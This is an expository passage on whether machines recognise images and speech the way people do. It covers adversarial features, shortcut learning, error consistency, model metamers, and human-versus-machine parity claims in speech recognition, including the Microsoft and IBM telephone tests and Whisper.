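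Their definitions make this exact. Let the label *y* be +1 for one category and −1 for the other, and let *g*(*x*) measure how strongly picture *x* shows some feature. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the most harmful change *δ* within a limit *b*:

$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big]>0\qquad\quad\text{robustly useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le b}y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

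Suppose *y g*(*x*) averages 0.5 over ordinary pictures, and an attacker can lower it by 2 in every picture. The average over the altered pictures is then −1.5, so the feature helps with ordinary pictures but misleads on altered ones. Standard training uses only the average over ordinary pictures.

To show that networks learn such features, the team changed each CIFAR-10 training picture very slightly so that an ordinary network would put it in a randomly chosen category, then labelled the picture with that category. For example, a picture of a dog might be changed so that the network classified it as a cat, and then be labelled "cat". To a person, almost every label looked wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training.

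In a second, more striking version of the experiment, the new label depended on the old one. For example, every picture of a dog was labelled "cat". A network that learned what the animals in these pictures look like would call every ordinary dog a cat and score zero. The network trained on them scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the tiny changes, and what it learned also held for ordinary cats.

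The second network may have copied what the first had learned from correct labels, but that knowledge could reach it only through the tiny changes. This supports the claim that the changes carried information about real categories, but not that the first network would have needed them to recognise a cat.

The result also helps explain why changes computed for one network often fool another. If both have learned the same faint patterns from similar data, reversing those patterns misleads both. Network designs that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also more easily fooled by changes computed for the original network, which supports this explanation.

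Ilyas and his co-authors don't claim that every harmful change works this way. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed changes from which no network could learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the faint patterns count as real, useful features. It argues that if these patterns were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general descriptions of pictures from them alone. Its title indicates that they fall short of that standard.

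A pattern that predicts the label may be a property of the object, or it may be an artefact of the equipment or the processing, as lens flare is. A network might detect something real about cats that people miss, just as some birds' feathers have colours that other birds can see and people can't. An artefact can be regular and still mislead someone who doesn't know its cause. If very different methods all find the same pattern, it is less likely to be an artefact of one of them, but they could all be detecting a trace that the camera left in the images.

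If patterns that people don't notice do predict the correct label, a network that relies on them for ordinary pictures isn't making an error, and on some tasks it may detect things that no person could. But someone who uses the network can't check what its answers are based on by looking at the picture, and it will fail when something removes a pattern that nobody knew was there.

### People use context too

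People, like networks, use context to recognise objects, but they depend on it less. Geirhos and his co-authors cite experiments in which people recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings. When those surroundings are missing, people's answers change much less than a network's.

Animals take shortcuts too. Rats once seemed to find their way through a maze by small differences in colour, even though rats see colour poorly. They were actually smelling the paint. Animals that have learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fail to learn a second, equally good signal. This resembles the networks that learned the digits and ignored the trucks, though the causes may differ.

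People also learn from different data. Someone who carries a kettle from the sink to the stove and then to the table sees the same object against three backgrounds within a minute. Photographs on the web mostly show it in one place. A little of this variety would be enough to change the best rule in the example of kettles and teapots. If the background is uninformative in a share *s* of the training pictures and 95% reliable in the rest, its overall reliability is

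$$0.95\,(1-s)+0.5\,s\;=\;0.95-0.45\,s$$

This falls below shape's 90% once *s* exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. A learner with no special understanding of kettles would then do best by following shape. Some of the difference between people and machines may therefore come from what they have seen rather than how they learn. It is hard to say how much, because researchers cannot limit a child's visual experience to ImageNet.

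### What makes a cue illegitimate

If people use context, a cue can't be wrong just because it lies outside the object. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other, but researchers who study these failures rarely apply that test. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) examined 287 papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. Researchers more often called a correlation spurious because it didn't hold on other data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), might do harm (80) or was one that people wouldn't use (53). Some papers gave more than one reason.

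Each of these standards leaves a question open. No rule works on all conceivable data, so someone has to specify which data it should work on. Relevance depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the example of sorting birds into land birds and water birds. The water behind a duck is a shortcut if the task is to classify the bird by its features, but it is the relevant cue if the task is to classify the habitat. Bell and Wang describe an ImageNet photograph of a person holding a fish, whose only correct label is "tench". The person is irrelevant only because of the list of labels. Differing from people may also not be a fault in a system meant to outperform them.

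Whether a cue is legitimate depends on which claim of parity with people is being judged. If the claim is only that the machine and the people scored equally on one benchmark, any cue in the pictures is acceptable. If the claim is that the machine will do as well as people in some use, a cue is illegitimate when it will fail in that use on inputs that people still recognise. A stove is then an acceptable cue for a camera fixed above a cooker but a bad one for a household robot. A cue that people do not use is a fault in itself only if the claim is that the machine recognises things by the same means as people.

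### What wider training data can cure

More varied training data helps most when the misleading correlation comes from how the pictures were collected. Copyright tags on horse photographs are an example, since the tags have nothing to do with horses. Adding horse photographs from other sources makes the tag a less reliable cue, so the model may not learn to use it. Adding more photographs from the same source won't help, because they repeat the correlation.

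Adding enough varied pictures to change the best rule may still not change the rule a network learns. In Shah's experiment, the networks relied on the simple cue even though it was the less reliable one. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the preference for simplicity can do harm even when the data are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut, because one group of pictures is more complex for the model than another.

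The larger network in D'Amour's study, trained on 300 million extra pictures, was about twice as accurate as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet and five times as accurate on pictures with altered contrast, though some of that gain may be due to its size rather than the extra pictures. Yet accuracy on altered contrast varied more among its 30 versions than among the ResNet-50 networks, even though all 30 started from the same trained network. The extra data therefore did not determine how each version would behave.

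Results from 2025 and 2026 are also mixed. The leading models that Li and colleagues tested in 2025 coped with distortions that were rare in web data, so broad training can enable models to handle kinds of picture it did not include. But in the 2026 tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, vision-language models trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains still gave the usual number of legs, ears or other parts for 39.1% of the altered pictures.

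More photographs of dogs would not have helped much with the legs, because nearly all dogs have four. The correlation exists in the world, so even a representative collection contains it. A developer has to find or create exceptions to make "four" an unreliable answer. A car manufacturer can do that for wheel nuts by removing some and photographing the wheels, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know in advance which missing parts users will need the model to notice.

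## Comparing the mistakes of people and machines

A person and a machine might each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly. If they miss the same ten, the same things probably made those pictures hard for both. If they never miss the same picture, they are unlikely to be recognising things in the same way. Their accuracy is 90% in both cases, but a tester can tell the cases apart by comparing their answers picture by picture.

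### Agreement beyond chance

Two observers will share some mistakes by luck, and will agree on most pictures simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, allow for this with a measure called error consistency. It looks only at whether each answer was right or wrong. If the observers' accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of pictures on which they would agree by chance is

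$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The first term covers pictures that both get right, and the second those that both get wrong. Error consistency compares this with the agreement actually observed:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 1 means the two are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs, 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

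Two observers with 90% accuracy agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the pictures. If they actually agree on 85%, error consistency is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. In a test of 1,000 pictures, each would make 100 mistakes, and they would share 25 of them instead of the 10 expected by chance.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler interpretation of error consistency. If two observers are equally accurate, it is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. A value of 0.17 corresponds to copying about one answer in six.

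The same formula can be applied to Andrej Karpathy's contest with GoogLeNet, in which he and the model missed 30 of the same pictures out of 1,500. Chance would have produced about five shared misses, and error consistency comes to about 0.30. Some of that consistency comes from wrongly labelled pictures, which count against both sides however they reached their answers, rather than from a shared way of seeing.

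Observers that use similar methods must make similar mistakes, but a high value would not prove that two observers use the same method. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two computer procedures that sort a list in different ways and always produce the same result.

### Networks that err alike

The 2020 study compared 16 convolutional networks with ten people on three sets of unusual pictures: line drawings, black silhouettes, and pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. On all three sets, the networks' mistakes matched one another more closely than the people's did. The closest match, with a value of 0.79, was between two networks of different design, one with 18 layers and the other with 121.

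The team also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system. Unlike a standard network, it feeds some of its results back into earlier steps. The table shows average error consistency on the pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| One person and another | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
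| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S made almost the same mistakes as ResNet-50, and its mistakes were no more like people's than those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Networks with better ImageNet scores made mistakes more like people's on the silhouettes, but not on these pictures or the line drawings.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies. The figures in the table support this less directly than they appear to, because a large difference in accuracy limits error consistency. The scoring counted only the shape's category as correct, so people averaged 77.5% and ResNet-50 only 18%. On at least 59.5% of the pictures, one must have been right and the other wrong. This caps their error consistency at about 0.12, even if people also got right every picture that ResNet-50 did. ResNet-50's 0.068 is over half of that maximum,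 and it could not have come near 0.331.

The networks' low accuracy is a real difference from people, because it comes from following texture where people follow shape. Error consistency adds little to that finding here. A network trained to rely on shape reached an error consistency of 0.195, but some of that rise may come from a higher limit on the score. The evidence that the networks resemble each other is stronger, because CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had the same accuracy and nothing forced their mistakes to coincide.

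### How many pictures it takes

Error consistency is also a noisy measure, because it depends heavily on the few pictures that observers get wrong. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, a test of 400 pictures gave a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide. The gap between people and machines that Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2021 was roughly the same size. They tested 52 models on 17 sets of distorted or redrawn pictures and found that the models made different mistakes from people, but that models trained on more pictures often made more human-like mistakes.

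Klein's team reanalysed those results by repeatedly resampling the recorded answers at random and recalculating the scores. People were still more consistent with one another than any model was with people. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because each model's range of recalculated scores overlapped with those of its neighbours. Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, uses the same human data. A CLIP model ranked first for error consistency, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

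Resampling accounts for chance but not for differences in accuracy. Klein and colleagues point out that two people usually have similar accuracy, so they can reach higher values than a person paired with a machine. Part of the gap between human pairs and human-machine pairs may therefore come from the measure itself.

They recommend showing each observer at least 1,000 pictures, hard enough that accuracy is around 75% and no more than 90%. Near 100% there are too few mistakes to compare, and if one observer is perfect, error consistency is zero however the other performs. When people get exactly half the pictures right, error consistency equals the share of answers the machine would have to copy from them to produce the observed agreement, whatever the machine's accuracy.

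### Models that match people on strange distortions

The best models on LAION-C matched or beat people, so the benchmark is useful for testing whether models now also make mistakes like people's. Li and colleagues report error consistencies between models and people of 0 to 0.4, although a caption in the same paper gives the range as 0.15 to 0.45. Older models had a similar range on other images. Li and colleagues infer that models have improved without becoming more human-like, and they speak of "super-human strategies".

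Only one person saw each LAION-C picture, so nobody can calculate how consistent people were with each other on this test, which makes it hard to say whether 0.4 is low. Two people's consistency was only 0.33 on the pictures with conflicting cues, and it might also be modest on mosaics and glitched pictures. The range also includes weak models, whose values may be low because their accuracy is low. The models' large lead on covered objects is better evidence that they use different information from people, since people using the same information should have done about as well.

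### Ranking distortions by how hard people find them

A strong blur and a mild loss of contrast are hard to compare by their program settings. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) instead measured each distortion by how much it lowers human accuracy. They took 14 of the 17 picture sets from the 2021 study, in which several people had seen the same pictures, and compared those people's answers with those of 31 models.

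The team first converts each person's accuracy *a* to ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), as Taori and colleagues did. The difficulty score is then

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}}-\bar{l}_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

Both averages are of the converted accuracies, and *s* is the standard deviation of the converted accuracies on clean pictures. On clean pictures the average was 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and *s* was 0.28. If everyone scored 70% on a blurred set, its average would be 0.85 and its difficulty score would be (0.85 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −4.6.

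A statistical program used this score to sort the distortions into four groups: about as easy as clean pictures, moderately hard, very hard, and so severe that people were only guessing. The last group contained 11 of the 65 combinations of distortion and strength. Xu and colleagues left it out of the comparison with models because people could not recognise the pictures, which left no human recognition to compare with. Averages that include such pictures can make models look less human than they are.

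Besides error consistency, Xu and colleagues measured how often two observers who both misidentified a picture gave the same wrong answer, again allowing for chance. The two measures can differ. When contrast was very low, people largely agreed on which pictures were too hard but gave different wrong answers. Some other distortions seemed to suggest a particular wrong object, and people often made the same mistake.

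For each distortion, the team divided a model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other. The ranking of the model families depended on the difficulty:

- On moderately hard pictures, CLIP, BLIP (another model trained on pictures with text) and convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were. A vision transformer cuts a picture into squares and relates each square to all the others.
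- On very hard pictures, vision transformers were about as close to people as CLIP and BLIP, and convolutional networks were well behind. With strong blur or noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero.

At both levels of difficulty, no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. A single "human-likeness" score would not show that the models' ranking changed between the two levels, so a supplier who quotes one should say how hard the pictures were.

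The reasons for the ranking are less clear. CLIP and BLIP were trained on different and much larger collections than most of the other models, and Xu and colleagues say they can't tell whether design or training caused the differences. Unequal accuracy may also affect the ranking. If people score 80% on some moderately hard pictures and a vision transformer scores 95%, the transformer's error consistency with people can't exceed about 0.35, even if it errs only on pictures that people also miss. A model can therefore move down the ranking by getting more pictures right. Matching the pictures by human difficulty doesn't prevent this, because the machines' accuracy can still vary.

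The result is also limited because only about four people saw each distortion, and they saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The models tested did not include the current chat systems that answer questions about images.

### Guessing the machine's answer

People may understand a machine's mistakes even when they don't make the same ones. In 2019, Zhou and Firestone showed people images that had fooled networks, including abstract patterns that networks had labelled as familiar objects. They asked people to guess which label the machine had chosen, often giving them that label and one alternative. People picked the machine's label more often than they would have by chance.

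People can see why a machine might label a pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus, even if they would never call it one themselves. They can distinguish what a thing looks like from what it is, whereas a classifier can only output one of its categories. Some of the apparent difference between people and machines may therefore come from the responses available to them. Firestone later developed this idea as the distinction between performance and competence.

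Dujmović and colleagues replied in 2020 with a new analysis of the data and five further experiments. They found that the agreement between people and networks was much weaker and more variable than it had seemed, and that it depended on the images and on the labels offered. If the choice is between "school bus" and "strawberry", for instance, a person can decide from the colour yellow alone. For images made by some established methods, people did not agree with the networks at all.

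Part of the original finding still holds after the reply, since people could guess the machine's answer for some images. But picking the likelier of two labels requires much less similarity to the machine than making the same mistake unprompted, which error consistency measures. The experiments give buyers little reason to expect that their staff could predict a system's errors.

### Inputs that only the network finds alike

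Comparing mistakes covers only the pictures in the test. In 2023, Feather and colleagues instead constructed inputs that a network treats as equivalent to a given picture. They called these inputs model metamers, after the term for lights that have different mixtures of wavelengths but look the same colour to people.

A program can turn noise into an image that a network labels, for example, "kettle". It first records the values that a photograph of a kettle produces at a chosen layer of the network. It then adjusts the pixels of the noise until they produce nearly the same values at that layer. Later layers work only from those values, so the network gives the new image the same label as the photograph.

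When the team matched a late layer, people often could not recognise the resulting images, or sounds made to match networks for hearing. A metamer is the reverse of an adversarial perturbation because the network's output stays the same while the picture becomes meaningless to people. The network has discarded information that people need to recognise an object, such as the arrangement of a kettle's parts.

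Other networks, like people, often failed to recognise a network's metamers, which are images that produce nearly the same responses in that network as a natural image does. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network and not required by the task. Training networks to resist adversarial perturbations made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but did not remove the difference between people and networks.

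Metamers are strong evidence that networks and people recognise things differently, because they show directly that a network doesn't need the features people need. They tell us little about how networks perform in ordinary use, since a camera is unlikely to produce one. As with adversarial perturbations, nobody can run the same search on a brain, so there may be images that networks can tell apart but people can't.

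### What low agreement proves

If a machine is about as accurate as people on enough pictures, but agrees with them much less than they agree with each other, it is not recognising the pictures as people do. The agreement between people is an essential baseline because tired or inattentive people make random slips, which lower error consistency even when people use the same method.

Such a result counts against the claim that the machine uses human means. It doesn't make the machine's score any lower, and the machine's method may be the better one for the task. In some uses the difference is an advantage. Suppose that a person and a machine, or two machines, check the same pictures with 90% accuracy each. The probability that both are wrong about a picture is

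$$(1-p)^2+\kappa\,p(1-p)\;=\;0.01+0.09\,\kappa$$

A person and a network with an error consistency of 0.17 are both wrong on 2.5% of pictures. CORnet-S and ResNet-50, with an error consistency of 0.71, are both wrong on 7.4%. Comparing a network's answers with those of a second network may therefore reveal far fewer of its mistakes than comparing them with a person's. However, using a person means settling disagreements on 15% of pictures instead of about 5%.

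The disadvantage is that people can't use their own experience to predict where the machine will fail, which is why Xu and colleagues argue that human-like errors make a system easier to trust. When someone must decide whether to rely on the machine, low error consistency is a reason to test it on more kinds of input, including those that people find easy.

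## Applying the tests to speech recognition

Speech recognition has followed much the same sequence as image classification. Developers claimed that their systems matched humans on a standard test, other researchers remeasured human performance and got a different result, and unfamiliar recordings then exposed large differences between systems with similar scores. Speech is harder to score, however, because a transcript can have any length and conversations often have no agreed correct transcript.

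### Word error rate

To score a transcript, a program lines it up with a reference transcript and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. It counts substituted words (*S*), words missing from the transcript (*D*, for deletions) and added words (*I*, for insertions). If the reference has *N* words, the word error rate is

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Suppose a speaker says "please put the kettle on the stove" and the recogniser outputs "put the cattle on the the stove". It left out "please", replaced "kettle" with "cattle" and added a second "the". Three errors in seven words give a word error rate of 43%. Some researchers report word accuracy instead, which is 100% minus the word error rate, or 57% here.

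Added words raise the number of errors but not *N*, so the word error rate can exceed 100%. If someone says only "stop" and the recogniser writes "thank you for watching", one substitution and three insertions give a rate of 400%. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, prefers the match error rate, which adds *I* to the denominator and so never exceeds 100%. The match error rate is 38% for the kettle sentence and 100% for "stop". Word error rate is useful for estimating how much correction a transcript needs, while match error rate is closer to how much of the message was lost.

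Formatting can change the score more than recognition does. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a nine-word sentence ending in "is not forty two". A recogniser writes the ending as "isn't 42" and uses an American spelling. The word error rate is 67% for the raw text and 56% without capitals and punctuation. It falls to 0% when a program also standardises spellings, contractions and numbers. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the testers standardised the human and machine transcripts in the same way.

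### Parity on read speech

*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) reported that its recogniser was competitive with human transcribers "in several cases". The transcribers were crowdsourced workers, and the cases were recordings of someone reading aloud. On two sets of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the system had word error rates of 3.60% and 4.98%, compared with 5.03% and 8.08% for the workers. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings that later became the standard test for recognisers, the system had 5.33% and the workers 5.83%. The workers still made fewer errors on accented and noisy recordings.

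With read speech, the text exists before the recording, so the reference transcript doesn't depend on what a listener heard. But read speech is the easiest kind to transcribe, because readers seldom hesitate, break off or interrupt one another.

### Parity on telephone calls

The test Microsoft used for its 2016 claim has two parts of over 21,000 words each. Switchboard consists of calls between strangers, and in CallHome friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The table shows word error rates in per cent from the revised paper by Xiong and colleagues and from IBM's reply, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*.

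| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM's system | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| IBM's transcriber 1 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 2 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 3 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

Microsoft's system made about 21 fewer word errors on Switchboard than the company's human transcribers. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, confirm that this difference was not statistically significant. The score therefore supports a claim that the system matched those transcribers, but not that it outperformed them.

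Microsoft and IBM got different human scores because they gave people different transcription tasks. Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of recordings a week to a commercial transcription firm, and one week it added the test recordings without comment. One person typed each transcript from scratch, and another listened and corrected it. Both heard the same short fragments as the machine, one side of the call at a time.

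IBM's transcription firm knew about the experiment. It chose three native speakers of American English with a record of good work and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Each transcriber spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of speech and listened to it three or four times. A fourth, senior transcriber checked all their transcripts. According to Stolcke and Droppo, IBM's transcribers could also hear the whole conversation.

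After seeing the scores, IBM used its best transcriber as the human baseline. This choice matters on Switchboard, where IBM's system beat one of the three transcribers and lost to the other two. On CallHome, all three were well ahead of both systems. Much of the difference on CallHome between Microsoft's transcribers and IBM's best one came from skipped words. For example, Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times, while IBM's best transcriber left it out 20 times. Xiong and colleagues suggest that professionals working at speed may skip words they are unsure of.

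The parity claim therefore holds against ordinary commercial transcription, but on CallHome it fails against more careful work. Stolcke and Droppo accept that IBM tested the limits of human accuracy more thoroughly, and add that people could do even better, for example by discussing their disagreements. A buyer who would otherwise pay for ordinary transcripts can reasonably use Microsoft's baseline, but it doesn't measure how well people can understand a telephone call.

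### When people also write the answers

Telephone calls have no script, so the reference is itself a human transcript. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes such recordings, compared transcripts of a similar test and found that very careful ones differed by 4.1 to 4.5% and quick ones by 9.6%. A transcriber with an error rate of 5.1% is therefore about as close to the reference as careful transcribers are to one another. A recogniser that transcribed every word correctly would still be marked wrong wherever the reference was wrong, so a test like this can't reliably rank people or recognisers with error rates far below that level of disagreement.

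The score also depends on knowing the transcription conventions. The reference distinguishes "hmm", which counts as a word, from hesitations such as "uh", which a transcriber may leave out without penalty. On Switchboard, the most common substitution by Microsoft's transcribers was "hmm" for a hesitation. Microsoft's team adjusted the human transcripts by trial and error to fit the scoring rules, and Stolcke and Droppo concede that this was effectively "cheating" in favour of the human transcribers.

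The system confused hesitations such as "uh", which show that the speaker wants to go on, with acknowledgements such as "uh-huh", which invite the other person to go on. It made this mistake 29 times on Switchboard, while Microsoft's transcribers made it only four times. Those 29 errors exceed the gap in total errors between the system and the transcribers. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the two sounds were confused in the quick transcripts used for training.

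### What the telephone test kept the same

IBM's team found that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appeared in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. They argued that recognisers are good at memorising the speech patterns of speakers in the training data, which would inflate the Switchboard score.

Stolcke and Droppo tested whether Microsoft's system benefited from having trained on some of the test speakers' voices by scoring familiar and new speakers separately. The system's average word error rate was 5.9% on the 36 familiar speakers and 7.5% on the four new ones. Human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, had a similar gap, at 6.0% and 7.7%, so the new speakers were apparently just harder to understand. Four new speakers are too few to rule out a small benefit from familiar voices, but there is no sign of a large one.

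The kind of conversation better explains the poor CallHome scores. IBM trained its system on 1,960 hours of calls between strangers and only 15 hours of CallHome recordings. The system's error rate rose by 4.8 points, from 5.5% on Switchboard to 10.3% on CallHome, while the best transcriber's rose by 1.7 points. Careful people also lost much less accuracy than the machines did on ImageNetV2.

Microsoft's transcribers, however, lost 5.4 points, about as much as the machines. They had only isolated fragments, and relatives on the telephone refer to people and events that a stranger can identify only from the rest of the call. Some of the advantage of IBM's transcribers may therefore have come from context that Microsoft's system could not use, because it treated each utterance separately. That is a good reason to discount the gap when judging how well a machine recognises sounds, but not when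 judging whether it can replace a transcriber, who would normally have the whole recording.

Microsoft's system had much higher word error rates on two CallHome speakers than on the others, at 37.5% and 64.7%. Each had shared one end of the line with someone who did most of the talking, and the system treated each end as one speaker. The average of 11.0% does not reveal this weakness, although handing someone the telephone is ordinary.

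### Mistakes on telephone calls

People and machines made more similar mistakes on these calls than on unusual pictures. Speakers who were hard for Microsoft's transcribers were usually hard for its system too, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. Both made most of their mistakes on short words such as "I", "it" and "and".

Stolcke and Droppo also showed visitors at a speech-technology conference the reference, the human transcript and the machine transcript of an utterance, and asked them which transcript was human. Visitors were right in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. They could not play the recording, and many of the errors were single short words that gave little indication of who had made them. The experiment therefore shows that the errors looked alike in writing, but not that the machine used the same cues in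 the sound as people do.

### Whisper and recordings from the web

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is the speech counterpart of CLIP. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of multilingual recordings from the internet, paired with transcripts that nobody had carefully checked. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) compares Whisper with a recogniser with about the same word error rate on LibriSpeech. On other collections of recordings, Whisper made about half as many errors as that recogniser. This advantage is the speech equivalent of the effective robustness that Taori and colleagues measured for images.

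*Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) reports a later experiment with the same pattern. On LibriSpeech, the older recogniser wav2vec2 had a word error rate of 2.2%, and Parakeet, a newer one trained on web-scale data, had 1.7%. On a set of noisy recordings, the rates were 29.8% for wav2vec2 and 5.0% for Parakeet. A buyer who chose between them by their LibriSpeech scores would have had almost no warning of this difference.

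*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) attributes Whisper's robustness to the size and variety of its training data. As with CLIP, much of this robustness may come from training on inputs similar to those in the tests. Size alone does not explain it, since Parakeet was trained on about 120,000 hours of English, less than a fifth of Whisper's total.

Newer recognisers have overtaken Whisper on many tests. In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) ran four recognisers on eight collections of difficult speech, and a larger version of Parakeet did best overall. In an October 2026 test on banking questions, Qwen3-ASR had an average word error rate of 11.1%, against 16.6% for Parakeet and 16.7% for Whisper Turbo, a faster version of the large Whisper model. No single system has therefore replaced Whisper for every purpose.

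Scores on public tests have also become less trustworthy. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) checked 11 leading recognisers for signs that developers had fitted them to the tests. Some reference transcripts in VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, are wrong, and some models reproduced the wrong words instead of what the speaker had said. When the researchers silenced a name or number in a recording, some models wrote it anyway. Some also followed a test's choice between spellings such as "Mr." and "mister", which sound the same.

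To find out what prompted the wrong words, the team had synthetic voices read the correct text. If a model transcribes a generic voice correctly but repeats the wrong transcript for a voice that imitates the original speaker, it has probably linked the sound of that recording with its reference transcript. This shortcut is unusual because it depends on recognising the test. Most of the 11 models showed at least one of these signs. The researchers describe their results as preliminary. They work for Hume AI, which sells voice technology and has an interest in a new benchmark. Buyers can avoid the problem by testing models on newly recorded speech.

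### Listeners and machines in noise

De Oliveira and colleagues asked 20 people to transcribe recordings averaging 11 seconds, some clean, some noisy, and some processed by noise-removal programs. The participants could pause and replay each recording as they liked. The table shows word accuracy in per cent. Its last two columns cover the programs that gave people the highest and lowest accuracy.

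| | Clean | Noisy | Noise removed, best for people | Noise removed, worst for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 85.6 | 81.2 | 69.0 |
| QuartzNet (small, older) | 94.6 | 58.2 | 71.2 | 59.7 |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1 | 70.2 | 81.1 | 68.5 |
| Parakeet | 97.0 | 95.0 | 89.8 | 73.4 |
| Whisper Turbo | 98.1 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 77.9 |

The newer recognisers were more accurate than people in every column. These people were not professional transcribers, and they missed about 5% of the words even on clean recordings, probably in part because of typing slips. Slips can't explain the result in noise, though, because noise lowered people's accuracy by 9.5 points and Parakeet's by only 2.0. In 2026 it is therefore not true that machines in general cope worse with noise than people do, although it was true of QuartzNet, which matched people on clean speech and fell 27 points behind them in noise.

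Removing the noise lowered accuracy for people and the newer recognisers but raised it for QuartzNet. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the newer systems were trained on plenty of noisy speech but little speech with the traces that noise removal leaves behind. But the program in the last column lowered people's accuracy by 16.6 points, almost as much as the 21.6 points Parakeet lost, so most of the loss probably comes from damage to the speech itself.

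Patman and Chodroff (2024) had already found that the large version of Whisper did better than British listeners in every condition tested except the background noise of a pub. The other recognisers did worse than the listeners.

People did better in a study of emergency radio. Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, had a synthetic voice read number plates in the alphabet that police and pilots use ("Alfa", "Bravo"). They compressed the recordings as a digital radio does and corrupted the data in bursts of six lengths. Twenty-nine online workers each heard 60 recordings, once each, and typed the number plates.

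The workers were significantly more accurate than Google's recogniser in every condition, and more accurate than two sizes of Whisper in nearly all. With the shortest bursts, three of the four comparisons with Whisper showed no significant difference, and Whisper was slightly ahead in two of those three. The workers' lead grew as the bursts got longer.

Models from the Whisper family thus did better than people in one study and worse in the other. The kind of speech may explain part of this difference. A recogniser can use the other words in a sentence to guess one that noise has covered, but it cannot use the other letters on a number plate to guess a missing one. Corrupted radio data is also likely to be much rarer in web recordings than traffic or chatter.

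The procedure may also have favoured people, who knew that every answer was a number plate, while the recognisers had no such information. A separate program partly made up for this by matching each word in the transcript to the most similar one in the radio alphabet and extracting the plate, but only after the recogniser had produced its transcript. A fairer test would restrict the recogniser to the radio alphabet from the start, as the makers of a real emergency system could.

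### Accents, speed and overlapping talk

In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) at the British bank NatWest tested recognisers on the kind of questions customers ask about their spending. Ninety people read such questions aloud in quiet surroundings, and the team then used software to degrade the 2,919 recordings. The table gives the word error rate across the recognisers for each condition.

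| Condition | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean | 6.0 |
| Echo | 9.8 |
| Added noise, music or chatter | 11.8 |
| Telephone sound | 12.9 |
| Another person talking | 20.0 |
| Several device and transmission faults together | 28.6 |

Overlapping talk is hard because, unlike noise, the second voice is also speech. The recogniser has to identify whose words to write down as well as what they are. The tests included no human listeners, so the table doesn't show how much people's errors would rise under the same conditions.

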